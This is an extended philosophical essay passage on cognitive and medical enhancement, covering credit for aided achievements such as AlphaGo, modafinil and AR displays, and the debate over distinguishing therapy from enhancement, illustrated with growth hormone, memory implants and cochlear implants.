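People who take enhancers usually choose to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Frances Kamm and others reply to Kass that someone who decides on an enhancement after careful reflection is not passive. People also reflect on what they want when they decide to study or train. Ronald Cole-Turner holds that enhanced people's achievements remain their own.

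Kass had anticipated this reply. He wrote that choosing to drink alcohol does not make a person the agent of the change that follows, although the law may hold them responsible for it. This seems right. A tourist who charters a helicopter to the top of Everest has deliberated, chosen and paid, but still hasn't climbed it. *Achievement and Enhancement* cites several philosophers who think people are connected to their achievements by intending an outcome and acting to bring it about, but the tourist does both. Kamm's reply therefore shows that enhanced people do something, but not how much of the success is due to them.

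Another reply is that help doesn't always make the whole task easier, because people may use it to attempt something harder. Gordon imagines two interior designers, each with 50 pieces of furniture to arrange in a customer's home. One works from photographs and imagination. The other tries out arrangements in augmented reality, which superimposes digital objects on what she sees in the rooms. Gordon suggests that the designer using augmented reality might put in more effort, because being able to test so many options makes her feel she ought to, while the other may settle for the first arrangement that works. A busy designer might instead use the same tool to finish early, so whether an aid reduces effort depends on what people do with the effort it saves.

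Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard focus on ability. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement and the value of achievements* discusses their example of Moddy, a student who takes the stimulant modafinil while working on a maths puzzle that she would otherwise have given up on from exhaustion or frustration. Carter and Pritchard argue that her success may still be due mainly to her considerable mathematical skill. The paper then considers a version in which the puzzle is Fermat's Last Theorem, and Moddy has spent over a decade combining several branches of mathematics to prove it. Her focus begins to fail near the end, and only the modafinil keeps her going until she has the proof.

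It would be absurd to credit this proof to her pharmacist, even though she could not have finished it without the drug. The example is strong evidence against any version of Sandel's argument in which depending on an aid is enough to lose the credit. It is weaker evidence against an argument based on effort, because that argument depends on how the drug helped her. If the drug kept her struggling with a hard problem, she exercised her will to the end. If it made the last stretch feel like play, that stretch was less of an achievement on Bradford's account, though the ten years before it were not.

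Credit is also connected to blame. Gordon (2024), in *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion*, discusses Vanessa Carbonell's example of a bystander who sees a man collapse on a railway platform. If she has learned CPR, she has a duty to try to revive him that she would not otherwise have. Gordon thinks the same would be true if she had acquired the ability from a phone app that times the chest compressions with sounds and pictures, rather than from a course. If we could blame her for not using the app, it is hard to see why she would deserve no credit for saving him with it.

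However, Gordon also reports a preliminary survey by Hannah Maslen and colleagues in which ordinary people saw no obvious link between taking cognitive enhancers and having more responsibility. Credit may also become harder to earn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Carter and Pritchard for the idea that we may expect more of enhanced people's achievements, just as we hold people with enhanced abilities to higher standards of care.

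### A marathon on roller skates

If Moddy had wanted only the solution to a puzzle, she could have looked it up. People do some things mainly for the result and others mainly for the sake of doing them, and Santoni de Sio, Robichaud and Vincent (2014), in *Who Should Enhance*, think this difference determines whether an aid is acceptable. They call surgery and civil aviation goal-directed activities, because their main point is an external goal, such as healing patients or getting passengers safely to their destination. Running and chatting with friends are practice-oriented, because their main point lies in the activity itself. To classify an activity, we can imagine removing one of its goals and ask whether the activity would still make sense. Few people would work full-time as a broker with no prospect of making money, and few would play a game they didn't find amusing, challenging or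 interesting.

Practice-oriented activities are defined by their rules. Without the rules of chess, people would only be moving pieces of wood around a board. Someone who enters a marathon on roller skates gains an unfair advantage and is also no longer running a marathon. Surgery has no comparable restriction on its methods. When cardiologists began using MRI scanners to find vascular problems, they were still practising cardiology, and arguably practising it better. Santoni de Sio and colleagues draw the same conclusion about a surgeon who takes a safe drug to avoid mistakes in a long operation. They think surgeons might even have a duty to take such a drug if it worked and nothing else could protect the patient, though they concede that the evidence for existing drugs is too weak to support that duty now.

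According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ethicist Maartje Schermer thinks that the outcomes of activities such as running a marathon cannot be separated from the activities themselves. On this view, a runner who gets her endurance from a drug instead of training misses part of what makes finishing a marathon valuable.

Swimming shows how the worry that technology cheapens an achievement differs from a complaint about fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the organizers of the Sydney Olympics dealt with unequal access to new "FastSkin" swimsuits by providing them to every team. Swimming's governing body later banned slippery full-body suits that trapped air and made swimmers more buoyant. Giving everyone these suits would not have solved the problem. Bioethics Today's *“Natural” Talents and Dedication* explains that they seemed to have changed the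 nature of the sport, because results depended more on technology and less on the swimmers' talent and dedication.

Leila's arithmetic can belong to either category. When she prices 47 crates, she needs the right total and may as well use a calculator. In an exam that tests whether she can multiply by hand, a calculator defeats the purpose. Santoni de Sio and colleagues think the same applies even to a non-competitive quiz, because a student who avoids the effort doesn't learn what the quiz was meant to teach. They would let a solitary Sudoku player take whatever drug she likes, since nothing of moral importance depends on her doing the puzzle unaided.

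This distinction explains better than Kass's argument or Sandel's why the same drug can seem welcome in an operating theatre and objectionable on a running track. But Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that most activities have both kinds of goal, and people disagree about which matters more. Some mountaineers refuse bottled oxygen on the highest peaks, while others mainly want to reach the top. The distinction also doesn't settle the question of credit. A patient can reasonably want the most automated operation available and have no reason to admire the surgeon for its success.

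### The surgeon and the man who placed the stones

Gordon compares two heart surgeons who both realize that a patient needs further monitoring because of a possible complication. The first examines the tissue around the heart, watches the patient's vital signs and refers to the medical records, then works hard to put all of this together. The second looks only at the heart while an augmented-reality display overlays the other information on her view, and she easily infers the risk.

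The display makes the second surgeon's task much easier, but Gordon argues that the surgeon still succeeds mainly because of her ability. An amateur with the same display would not notice the risk, because the inference requires medical training and experience. Gordon compares the display to a protein-rich breakfast that gives a mathematician the energy to find a proof. The mathematician might have failed without the breakfast, but it would not have helped someone without her talent find the proof.

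Gordon adds that the way information is presented always affects how well people think. In an experiment by the psychologist Karl Duncker, people saw much more easily that a tack box could hold a candle when the tacks were not in it. Nobody thinks less of their solution because the box was empty. A critic who discounts the surgeon's insight because her display helped her would have to discount many ordinary insights too, or explain why augmented reality is different.

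This is a good reply to Sandel, but it is weaker if achievement depends on difficulty, because the second surgeon did something easier and so, on Bradford's account, achieved less. The reply also depends on the display only presenting facts. Gordon contrasts the display with a futuristic brain-computer interface that would supply medical information on command, so that its user would hardly need medical skill. The display would come close to that interface if it also named the complication.

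In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. A DeepMind employee placed the stones on the board because AlphaGo could not do so itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, Nyholm (2023) imagines that this man had only a vague idea of how to play Go and secretly received AlphaGo's moves through an earbud. To Lee, he would have looked like a player of superhuman skill.

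Nyholm thinks the man would deserve no particular praise for the victory. Following Maslen and colleagues, he holds that praise typically requires special effort, talent, a significant sacrifice or some other excellence, and the man showed none of these by placing stones according to AlphaGo's instructions. The verdict might change if AlphaGo were part of the man's own mind, but Nyholm notes that even leading supporters of the extended mind thesis doubt that the thesis covers software that works so independently.

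Imagining a different person with the same aid is more revealing than imagining the same person without it. An amateur would fail in the surgeon's place, as would an ordinary student in Moddy's, but AlphaGo would still win with almost anyone in the employee's place. Removing the aid does distinguish the surgeon, who could have managed without her display, from the employee, who would have lost without AlphaGo. But Moddy would also have failed without her modafinil, and her proof still seems to be hers.

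Another difference is that the surgeon gets facts, draws the conclusion herself and may notice if a reading looks wrong, while the employee gets a finished decision that he cannot assess. Many cases fall in between. A strong player who understood AlphaGo's suggestions and sometimes rejected one for a good reason would deserve some of the credit, though perhaps not much if AlphaGo would have won anyway.

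### When nobody can take the credit

By Sandel's reasoning, AlphaGo's designers should get the credit that the employee does not deserve. They certainly deserve credit for AlphaGo, but they did not work out the winning moves any more than the employee did. AlphaGo learned from thousands of human games and then from millions of games against itself, and it developed strategies its designers had not thought of. Perhaps, then, nobody can claim the winning moves as an achievement.

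John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call this kind of loss an "achievement gap", the positive counterpart of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody is to blame. They assess an achievement by the value of the result, the person's causal contribution, the effort and time the person put in, and how voluntary it was. They argue that automation can reduce the first three. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may work very hard, but has little chance to use judgement or creativity. People who design the work and supervise the machines usually keep more of the achievement, though even they can lose some of it, as AlphaGo's designers did.

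In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter distinguishes two versions of this claim. The weaker is that automation may create some achievement gaps, and the stronger is that it may leave people with fewer opportunities for achievement overall. The Go match supports the weaker version. To establish the stronger one, we would also have to count the harder things people can attempt with the new tools.

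The same question can arise in mathematics. Suppose a company builds an AI system that proves a famous conjecture. The proof draws on decades of work by earlier researchers, but the system finds the last and hardest steps, which nobody at the company could have found. The company announces the proof as its own, and some of the earlier researchers complain that they have not received proper credit.

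Sandel's argument would support crediting the company, because it invented the system. But to the extent that the system found the proof itself, its makers are in the same position as AlphaGo's designers. Their achievement was building the system, and the proof is theirs only in a looser sense.

On Bradford's account, both the makers and the earlier researchers did difficult work competently, but that work produced the system and the earlier results. The system's search would lack the value she finds in human achievement unless the system exercised something like a will. The last steps of the proof may therefore be a great result without being anyone's achievement. An ability-based account leaves a similar gap, because the ability that best explains those steps seems to be the system's. But if Feinberg is right that credit comes in degrees, the earlier researchers' complaint makes sense.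 Their ability partly explains the proof, so they deserve some of the credit. Unlike the breakfast in Gordon's example, their work contributed mathematics.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues count scientific research as goal-directed. On that view, the AI hasn't spoiled the research, because the aim was to settle the question. A mathematician who does research mainly for the pleasure of working things out might disagree that this was the aim.

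Kass's worry about passivity applies less here than it would to an implant that simply left someone certain that a theorem was true. A mathematician who studies the proof until she understands it is learning from symbols and reasons, which is how Kass thinks people should learn. She did not discover the theorem, but her understanding of it is her own.

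## How do bioethicists separate therapy from enhancement?

A mathematician who needs glasses to read a proof still deserves full credit for understanding it. Critics who would judge a memory implant differently have to say which aids only bring people up to normal and which go further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists have separated therapy from enhancement by what doctors accept as treatment, by normal function and by diagnosable disease. Other philosophers define enhancement by its effect on well-being and don't separate it from therapy. A drug for short children has been the hardest test case for all of these approaches.

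### Two boys with the same predicted height

Since the late 1950s, doctors have given growth hormone to children whose bodies make too little of it. The hormone was scarce at first because it came from the pituitary glands of corpses. After a synthetic version became available in 1985, doctors could also consider it for children who were short for other reasons.

In 1990 David Allen and Norman Fost published an example in the *Journal of Pediatrics* about who should get growth hormone. Fox (2005), in *Human Growth Hormone and the Measure of Man*, gives an adapted version with two nine-year-old boys, Nate and Carl. Both are three standard deviations below the mean height for their age, so only about one boy in 740 would be this short. Both will probably reach 5 feet as adults. Nate had a brain tumour that left him with too little growth hormone. Carl makes a normal amount and is short because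 his parents are.

Neither boy is responsible for his height, and other children will tease them both the same way. If a doctor gives both boys the hormone, she seems to be treating Nate, but it is harder to say what she is doing for Carl.

Fox defends the usual answer, which is that only Nate is ill. A child with too little growth hormone may also have problems with kidney function, blood pressure and sexual maturation, so Nate's injections do more than make him taller. Carl's would only add height, and they would override a healthy body's pattern of growth. This difference is real, but it doesn't explain why a doctor should care about Nate's height and not Carl's. Fox quotes *From Chance to Choice*, by Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler, who find something "morally arbitrary" in addressing disadvantages that come from disease but not those from a normal but unlucky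 share of abilities.

### What doctors accept as treatment

The simplest approach is to let the health professions decide. Treatments are the interventions their standards of care endorse, and enhancements are those the professions consider outside their work. This is convenient for insurers, who can look up the standards. It also helps doctors who share a firm view of what medicine is for criticize colleagues who stray from it.

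But doctors do not all share such a view, and what they accept changes. Hofmann (2017), in *Limits to human enhancement*, notes that some forms of assisted reproduction were once considered enhancement and now count as treatment. In the 1950s, some American mothers considered giving their tall daughters oestrogen to stop them growing, because they feared tall girls would have trouble finding husbands. Murano (2017), in *Medicalising short children with growth hormone?*, uses this history to show how much social expectations can influence medical decisions.

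Regulators have disagreed about children like Carl. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Eli Lilly market growth hormone for very short children with no identified medical cause. The cut-off was 2.25 standard deviations below the mean height, roughly the shortest 1% of children. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) refused a similar request from another company, Ipsen. Carl would therefore qualify in the United States but not in the European Union.

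Murano (2020), in *A Disability Bioethics Reading of the FDA and EMA Evaluations*, compares the agencies' documents. The FDA had already approved the hormone for several other groups of short children, such as girls with Turner syndrome, a chromosomal condition. In those groups the drug treated the poor growth and not the underlying condition. The FDA argued that it would be unfair to exclude equally short children just because nobody knew why they were short. EMA experts described the children with unexplained short stature as healthy and were reluctant to put them through years of injections for "cosmetic reasons". They also thought a gain of 6 to 7 centimetres was modest and worried about tumours and diabetes in the long run.

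The EMA might have approved a safer or more effective drug, so its refusal does not rest entirely on the idea that Carl is healthy. Still, anyone who defines therapy by official practice has to say that the same injection changes from therapy to enhancement when a family moves from Boston to Berlin. They also cannot say which agency was right, because they have no standard apart from the practice itself.

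### Normal function

The philosopher Christopher Boorse tried to supply such a standard in the 1970s. On his biostatistical theory of health, we judge a person's body as follows:

1. Compare the person with a reference class: members of the same species, of the same sex and of similar age.
2. Find out what each organ or process typically contributes to survival and reproduction in that class. This contribution is its normal function.
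3. A person has a disease if some internal state reduces one or more of these functions below the typical level of efficiency. A person with no such reduction is healthy.

Therapy then preserves or restores normal function, while enhancement goes beyond it. The theory easily separates Nate from Carl because Nate's pituitary gland doesn't function normally and Carl's does. Their equal height doesn't matter, since Boorse assesses how the parts of the body work. He also means the theory to be purely descriptive, so it identifies diseases without implying that anyone should treat them.

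Norman Daniels used this description as a guide to fair access to care. In his 1985 book *Just Health Care*, he extended the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which requires fair equality of opportunity. He argued that disease and disability deprive people of opportunities, so society should provide care that keeps people functioning normally. This argument gives healthy people no equal claim to improvements. Daniels and James Sabin later proposed using normal function to decide which services are "medically necessary" (*Enhancement Uses of Medical Technology*).

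This approach usefully gives medicine one goal and lets doctors measure whether they have reached it. One difficulty is choosing the level to restore. *Ethical Issues in Enhancement* (2000) describes a piano tuner who injures his hand. After months of therapy the hand works as well as most people's, but he can no longer tune pianos. His therapists consider him cured. They are right if the norm is what people in general can do, and anything more would then be enhancement. But if the norm is what he could do before the accident, his therapy is incomplete.

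The second norm seems fairer to the tuner. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if gifted people can claim treatment whenever they fall below an exceptional level, others may ask why medicine shouldn't raise them to that level too. One could answer that only the tuner has lost something. But that answer gives up the idea that health means what is typical for the species, and it doesn't cover people born with a disability, who have no earlier level to return to.

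Disability scholars also object to using typical human ability as the goal. A powered wheelchair can carry its user further than most people can walk, and it would be absurd to make it stop where a walker would get tired so that it doesn't count as an enhancement.

### Two points on a memory test

Even someone who accepts Boorse's theory has to decide how far below the typical level a function must fall before it counts as impaired.

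Suppose that scores on a memory test are normally distributed, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Doctors diagnose an impairment below 70, two standard deviations below the mean, so about 2.3% of people qualify. Ana scores 69 and Ben scores 71. Each gets an implant that raises the score by ten points, so Ana reaches 79 and Ben 81.

Ana's implant counts as therapy and Ben's as enhancement, although they were almost equally forgetful beforehand and the implant did the same thing for both. Even with the implant, about nine people in ten have better memories than either of them. People like Ben are not rare. In a city of a million, about 22,800 people would score below 70, and another 8,200 would score between 70 and 72.

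Measurement error adds more uncertainty. If the test's typical error is three points and Ana's true score is 69, she would score above 70 on more than a third of retests. So whether her implant counted as therapy could depend on the day she took the test.

Whether Ben's implant is an enhancement also depends on the definition. He was never impaired, so the implant is not restoring his health. Erler and Müller define enhancement as improvement beyond the normal, and a score of 81 is well within the normal range, so on their definition his implant seems to be neither a therapy nor an enhancement. If enhancement means going beyond what health requires, his ten-point gain is an enhancement.

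Doctors face the same problem with growth hormone. Children with a severe deficiency are clearly ill, but Murano's 2017 paper explains that experts set the hormone level for the diagnosis by convention. Doctors may therefore classify a child with a partial deficiency as short for no known reason. Nate's case is unusually clear because of his tumour. Where a cut-off depends on rank, some children will always fall below it, even with treatment. Fox notes that if the shortest 1% of children grow taller, the next-shortest children become the shortest 1%.

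### Diagnosable disease

Eric Juengst and others have proposed a different test, based on the problem an intervention addresses. On this test, treatments address diagnosable diseases and disabilities, while enhancements act on healthy systems and traits. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser offer "malady" as a general term for these problems. Roughly, people have a malady if something about their own condition, other than their rational beliefs and desires, harms them or increases their risk of harm, and no separate outside cause keeps the harm going. The harms include death, pain, disability and the loss of freedom or pleasure.

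On this approach, Nate has a malady and Carl does not. Carl may suffer from teasing, but the other children cause that. The approach also fits how doctors ordinarily work, since they look for something wrong before they prescribe. It can even allow a treatment that leaves people better than normal, as long as it protects them from a particular disease.

The distinction depends on a reliable list of diseases, though, and people can add to that list. The drug companies had to give children like Carl a label before they could ask permission to treat them. The usual label is "idiopathic short stature", which means that a child is more than two standard deviations below the mean height and doctors have found no cause. It sounds like a disease, although doctors diagnose it by ruling diseases out. Murano (2020) reports that some EMA experts feared this misunderstanding and preferred "short healthy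 children". Others suggested "normal short stature", but their colleagues rejected that because it implied that no such child should ever be treated.

Doctors sometimes have good reason to name a new condition. They may have only just understood it, and a child with no diagnosis may have a disease that current tests miss. Allen (2013), in *Short stature in childhood*, discusses a boy of eleven and a half whose mother is 5 feet tall and whose father is 5 feet 6 inches. His parents' height suggests that he is like Carl. But his growth has slowed over two years, taking him from the third percentile to just below the first, which could be a sign of illness. Doctors can investigate whether he is ill, but no investigation can show whether being short is itself a disease. If they simply decide that it is, the line between therapy and enhancement again depends on professional convention.

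The test also excludes too much. Hofmann cites the objection that ordinary medicine includes contraception, obstetrics and cosmetic dentistry. A woman who takes the pill for contraception isn't treating a disease, but few people would call her enhanced.

### Well-being instead of health

Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane avoid these problems by defining enhancement without mentioning health or normality. On their welfarist account, an enhancement is a change in a person's biology or psychology that makes a good life more likely in that person's circumstances. Treating a disease usually does this, so Savulescu holds that treatments "are a subclass of enhancements" (quoted in Hofmann).

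This account no longer puts Ana and Ben on different sides of a line between therapy and enhancement. If ten more points improve their lives equally, the implant enhances them equally. The account also gives a sensible result for Solomon, the journalist whose memory drug left him unable to forget his failures. He remembers more, but if the self-doubt outweighs the benefit, the drug has not enhanced him.

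The newer account may not favour Carl's injections either. Both regulators found no good evidence that growth hormone improves the psychological well-being or quality of life of children like him. If being taller doesn't make Carl better off, his years of injections were not an enhancement on this account. The older accounts would call them an enhancement however he felt about them.

To use this account, we need some idea of what makes a life good, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about disease. Hofmann thinks that enthusiasts often confuse "better" with "more", and argues that they should have to say what will improve and give evidence for it. That demand is reasonable, but it is hard to meet for something as general as intelligence.

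The welfarist account, which counts insulin as an enhancement, partly changes the subject. Critics of enhancement want to object to some improvements without objecting to insulin, and they can still ask which enhancements are treatments. To show that this question is pointless, a welfarist has to argue separately that the answer makes no moral difference.

John Harris draws a more radical conclusion from his definition of disability. Hauskeller's *A Cure for Humanity* explains that Harris defines disability as a harmed condition that someone has a strong rational preference not to be in. Harris measures the harm against the available alternatives, not against what is normal for the species, so someone who can expect to live to 70 is at a disadvantage if others can live to 90. He comes close to making enhancement a kind of treatment, the reverse of Savulescu's view that treatment is a kind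 of enhancement. Hauskeller objects that the invention of a better memory would leave everyone with an ordinary one disabled, even people who had never noticed anything wrong. The term "disabled" would then no longer distinguish the people who most need help.

### Vaccines, old age and deafness

If therapy only restores normal function, vaccinating a healthy child against measles looks like an enhancement, yet almost everyone accepts it as ordinary medicine. If it is an enhancement that doctors should still provide, then the line between therapy and enhancement no longer marks the limit of medicine.

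Juengst replies that the vaccine protects against a particular disease. He would accept a genetic "vaccine" against predictable muscle damage, even if it made the muscles more resistant than normal, but not an attempt to improve a trait that is at no diagnosable risk of getting worse. This distinction works well for measles but less well for memory, because most people's memory does get worse. A 50-year-old could describe a memory implant as prevention, and so could a 20-year-old, though the decline would be further off.

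Old age is also difficult for Boorse, who compares people with others of their own age. An 80-year-old with a typical memory for 80 is healthy, so giving her the memory she had at 30 would be an enhancement. This will seem odd to her, since she is asking to get back something she has lost. But comparing her with young adults creates a different problem. Suppose the average 80-year-old scores 1.5 standard deviations below the average 30-year-old (another invented figure), and both groups' scores are equally spread out. The young people's cut-off would then class about 31% of 80-year-olds as impaired, instead of 2.3%. Most of that 31% would count as ill only because of the choice of comparison group.

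Cochlear implants seem at first to be an easy case of therapy. They stimulate the auditory nerve so that deaf people can hear sounds and often understand speech. *Qualitative assessment of patients' attitudes and expectations toward BCIs* (Schicktanz, Amelung and Rieger, 2015) cites a US estimate that about 324,000 people had received one by 2012. Humans typically hear, so on Boorse's theory the implant compensates for a dysfunction and is therapeutic.

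Many deaf people disagree that they have a deficit for surgeons to correct. They use a sign language and belong to a community that shares it. Hofmann mentions the deaf community's resistance to the implants, and Schicktanz and colleagues note that the technology depends on acceptance by that community as well as benefit to each patient. Under the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt's rival theory of health, people are completely healthy if they can reach all their vital goals in standard circumstances. A deaf woman who signs with her family, friends and colleagues may meet that condition, in which case the implant would not restore anything she lacks.

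A defender of Boorse can reply that her ears still do not work as human ears typically do, whether or not she minds. That seems true, but it doesn't show that she needs treatment, because Boorse never meant his theory to determine what anyone should treat. The same implant can be an unwanted extra sense for the woman who signs and obvious therapy for someone who loses their hearing at 60 and can no longer follow family conversations.

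### Treatments that exceed the norm

A working paper by the President's Council on Bioethics accepted that therapy and enhancement can overlap, but argued that a distinction was still worth looking for. Writers who call the overlap "therapeutic enhancement" measure it from different baselines.

Christopher Coenen and colleagues, whose classification Hofmann adopts, use the term for treatments that let patients perform better than they did before their illness or accident. Erler and Müller compare patients with people in general, so they include a paralysed person's brain-computer interface. Coenen's definition would exclude the interface if its user moved a cursor more slowly than she once did by hand. Conversely, if surgery made the piano tuner's hand steadier than before his accident, but no steadier than many other people's, it would meet Coenen's definition but not Erler and Müller's.

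The brain-computer interface restores an old ability in an unusual way without extending it. A device can also do more than restore an ability. If Ana's implant had raised her score from 69 to 140, the first few points would have corrected an impairment and the last few would have given her an exceptional memory. An engineer might have no way to correct the impairment without also enhancing her memory. A BMJ blog post calls interventions that do both for the same person "therapy-enhancements" and argues that there is a solid medical justification for providing them.

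Whether an intervention counts as therapy or enhancement depends on what it does for a particular person. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is therapy for a cyclist who has injured it and enhancement for one who only wants to win races. Operating on a healthy organ can also be therapy, as when surgeons operate on healthy stomachs to treat type 2 diabetes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there are no enhancement technologies as such, only enhancement uses. Most biomedical tools are first used as therapies and later for other purposes, but researchers tested some kinds of brain stimulation on healthy people's creativity before using them on patients.

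A neural implant would be a therapy for a paralysed man who needs it to operate a computer, but an enhancement for a healthy programmer who buys it to work faster. If we extend these terms beyond biomedicine, the same applies to software. A program that completes sentences could help one man communicate after a stroke has damaged his speech, and help another write advertisements twice as fast. A company that calls its product "medical" is describing its first customers, and perhaps its route through the regulators, but not everyone who will use it.

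### A vague line and no line

Many writers complain that the line between therapy and enhancement is unclear. Colleton (2008), in *The Elusive Line Between Enhancement and Therapy*, says that biotechnology has made enhancement possible without establishing a clear boundary between it and treatment. An unclear boundary does not imply that there is no difference between the two, although people often draw that conclusion. Day and night are different even though no exact moment separates them.

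Ana and Ben show that the line is vague. Any precise cut-off will separate people who are nearly alike, and 68 or 72 would have served as well as 70. But someone who scores 40 after a brain injury is very different from someone who scores 130 and wants 160, and moving the cut-off a few points would not reclassify either of them. Daniels, in *Normal Functioning and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction*, likewise assumes that we can draw the line reasonably clearly despite some grey areas and hard cases. Erik Malmqvist, who also defends the distinction, adds that avoiding disease is usually a more definite aim than enhancement. Geneticists can specify what would prevent cystic fibrosis much more easily than what would make a child intelligent.

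Harris offers an argument that there is no line between therapy and enhancement. His definition of disability removes the fixed human norm, which leaves nothing for an enhancement to exceed. The argument succeeds only if we accept that definition. Listing borderline cases doesn't show that there is no line, and neither does pointing out that one drug has both uses, since we have to tell the uses apart to count two of them.

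The two sides of the dispute over cochlear implants disagree about which norm to apply. Vagueness is not the problem here either, because a profoundly deaf person is nowhere near a cut-off and a better hearing test would settle nothing. *Justice in health care* (Ray, 2013) argues that nobody can apply the distinction between therapy and enhancement without first assuming something about disease, proper human functioning and the role of medicine, and that arguments about who should get care rest mostly on those assumptions. Daniels himself claims only a limited role for the distinction, which *Negative and Positive Genetic Interventions* (Daniels, 1998) calls an imperfect guide to the care that society must provide and a source of "warning flags" about what is permissible.

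Ray's argument allows a distinction between therapy and enhancement, but anyone who uses that distinction to criticize a device must justify the norm behind it. A critic who calls Ben's implant a mere enhancement assumes a norm that counts a score of 71 as healthy, and Ben can fairly ask for a defence of it.

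## Does it matter whether a device treats or enhances?

Ben's insurer could admit that no sharp line separates his memory implant from Ana's and still pay only for hers, because its budget is limited and it can't cover everything. But Ben can ask why coverage should end there, and why he should have to justify wanting a better memory when Ana doesn't have to.

### What health care owes people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the line between treatment and enhancement to the idea of futile treatment. A doctor has no duty to continue treatment that won't help, and on this view she also has no duty to do more for a patient who is already healthy. A doctor who provides an enhancement has to justify it in a way that she wouldn't have to justify setting a broken leg.

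The comparison is limited because an enhancement by definition does some good, while futile treatment does none. Anyone who refuses Ben has to explain why he should go without a benefit.

Norman Daniels argues that disease deprives people of opportunities. Modest talents are different, because they take away nothing that the person would otherwise have had. Society may owe something to people with few talents, but it can meet that obligation through schools, wages and taxes. This would explain why a health system is obliged to provide Ana's implant but not Ben's.

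On this argument, though, disease matters because it takes away opportunities. If Ben's poor memory keeps him out of nearly the same jobs as Ana's keeps her out of, the reason for helping her applies almost as strongly to him. Daniels can reply that a health service needs a rule it can apply without assessing everybody's whole life, and that normal function works tolerably well as that rule. This gives an insurer a good reason to use the line between treatment and enhancement, but it doesn't show that anyone who seeks enhancement is doing something suspect. Alexandre Erler argued in a 2017 article that the line is of limited use even as a guide to public policy.

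### Healing and mastery

For Michael Sandel, the line matters because of the attitude behind an intervention. He thinks enhancement expresses a drive to master nature, so he has to explain why medicine, which constantly interferes with nature, does not. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he answered that medicine has a limited aim, since people can have enough health but can always want more talent. Curing a child's illness lets her own abilities develop, whereas parents who try to buy her a higher IQ risk treating her as a project.

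Frances Kamm replied that cancer is also given by nature, so the fact that something is given is no reason to accept it. She also distinguished people's motives from whether their acts are permissible. Someone might take a memory drug to finish a novel, without wanting mastery. Even if someone did have the attitude Sandel dislikes, that fault in their character need not make the act wrong, just as a surgeon's vanity need not make an operation wrong.

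John Harris argued that we treat people to prevent harm and do them good, and that enhancement can do both. If scoring ten points higher on a memory test benefits someone with an impaired memory, it also benefits someone with a healthy one. This seems right, but it leaves open how much each of them benefits. A doctor could also agree with Harris and still put the worst-off patients first.

Allen Buchanan counts literacy, science and computers among humanity's enhancements. Nobody thinks that learning to read needs special justification, so calling something an enhancement should not by itself count against it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Buchanan, notes that treatment and enhancement might deserve different ethical responses even when one technology can do both.

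Risk is the most convincing reason to respond differently to treatment and enhancement. Suppose implanting a device carries a small chance of bleeding in the brain. A man who can neither move nor speak might reasonably accept that risk, while a healthy programmer who wants to type faster would have much more to lose and less to gain. Enhancements also involve trade-offs that depend on the setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of faster reflexes, which might help a fighter pilot but lead an airline pilot into more errors. In these cases, the line between therapy and enhancement gives a fair first guess about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, but a closer look at the person can overturn it.

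### Helen's glasses on a healthy shopkeeper

In *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, Vold and Hernández-Orallo imagine an 80-year-old called Helen who has Alzheimer's disease. She used to rely on paper labels around her home, but now she wears augmented-reality glasses that label objects, warn her of hazards, keep her diary, recognize her family and friends, and guide her when she goes out. Suppose Leila, the shopkeeper from the arithmetic examples, buys the same glasses. Her memory is normal, but she would like to greet every customer by name and know where each crate is.

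Helen needs her glasses far more than Leila does. Vold and Hernández-Orallo recount a real case, reported by the philosophers Zoe Drayson and Andy Clark, of Alzheimer's patients in an inner city who scored so badly on standard tests that their doctors expected to move them into full-time care. Yet the patients were coping alone at home, where the doctors found open cupboards, notes about what to do and when, and family photographs labelled with names. Patients like these often get worse when they leave such surroundings. Without her glasses, Helen might no longer be able to live at home, while Leila would have to ask a customer's name. A health service with only one pair should give it to Helen.

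This priority depends on how much each person stands to lose, and a diagnosis is only a rough sign of that. A retired man with a slight but diagnosable impairment might have a weaker claim than a healthy woman who has to keep track of medicines for six elderly relatives.

Therapeutic use is in some respects more troubling than enhancement. If the glasses mislabel a bottle of bleach, Leila will probably notice and Helen may not. Vold and Hernández-Orallo warn that a device meant to keep a patient under control could steer her with nudges that bypass her reasoning. They also worry about people who come to depend on a device that then fails. For healthy users, their main concern is experimentation without medical supervision, which might lead to something like addiction. Leila's glasses also identify customers who may never have agreed to be identified.

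But when a name appears in the lens, both women learn it the same way, and neither has recalled it unaided. Vold and Hernández-Orallo think both deserve "cognitive credit" for what they accomplish with a device closely integrated with their thinking. Their reasoning doesn't involve disease, and they explicitly extend it to healthy users. Anyone who denies that Leila really remembers her customers' names must also deny that Helen remembers her grandson's, even if it would be unkind to tell her so, because her illness doesn't affect whether reading a displayed name counts as remembering it.

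### When normal is the wrong goal

Calling Helen's glasses a therapy can also suggest that they should make her mind work like other people's. The philosopher Anita Silvers criticized medicine for a "fatal attraction to normalizing". She pointed out that when no treatment can give a disabled person typical functioning, technology can compensate, and may even give them more opportunities than most people have. For example, a powered wheelchair can keep going longer than a person can walk.

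Rehabilitation specialists distinguish restorative strategies, which repair an ability so that the person can do a task in the usual way, from compensatory ones, which help the person do it differently. Memory exercises would be restorative for Helen, and her glasses are compensatory. Vold and Hernández-Orallo discuss C. King's fictional example of Dana, who has a learning disability. Dana struggles to compare the factors in a complex decision, but when she sets them out in a Venn diagram, she decides as well as anyone. People who think only restoration is a real cure will regard the diagram as second best, and may prefer a treatment that acts on Dana's brain even if it works less well or has side effects.

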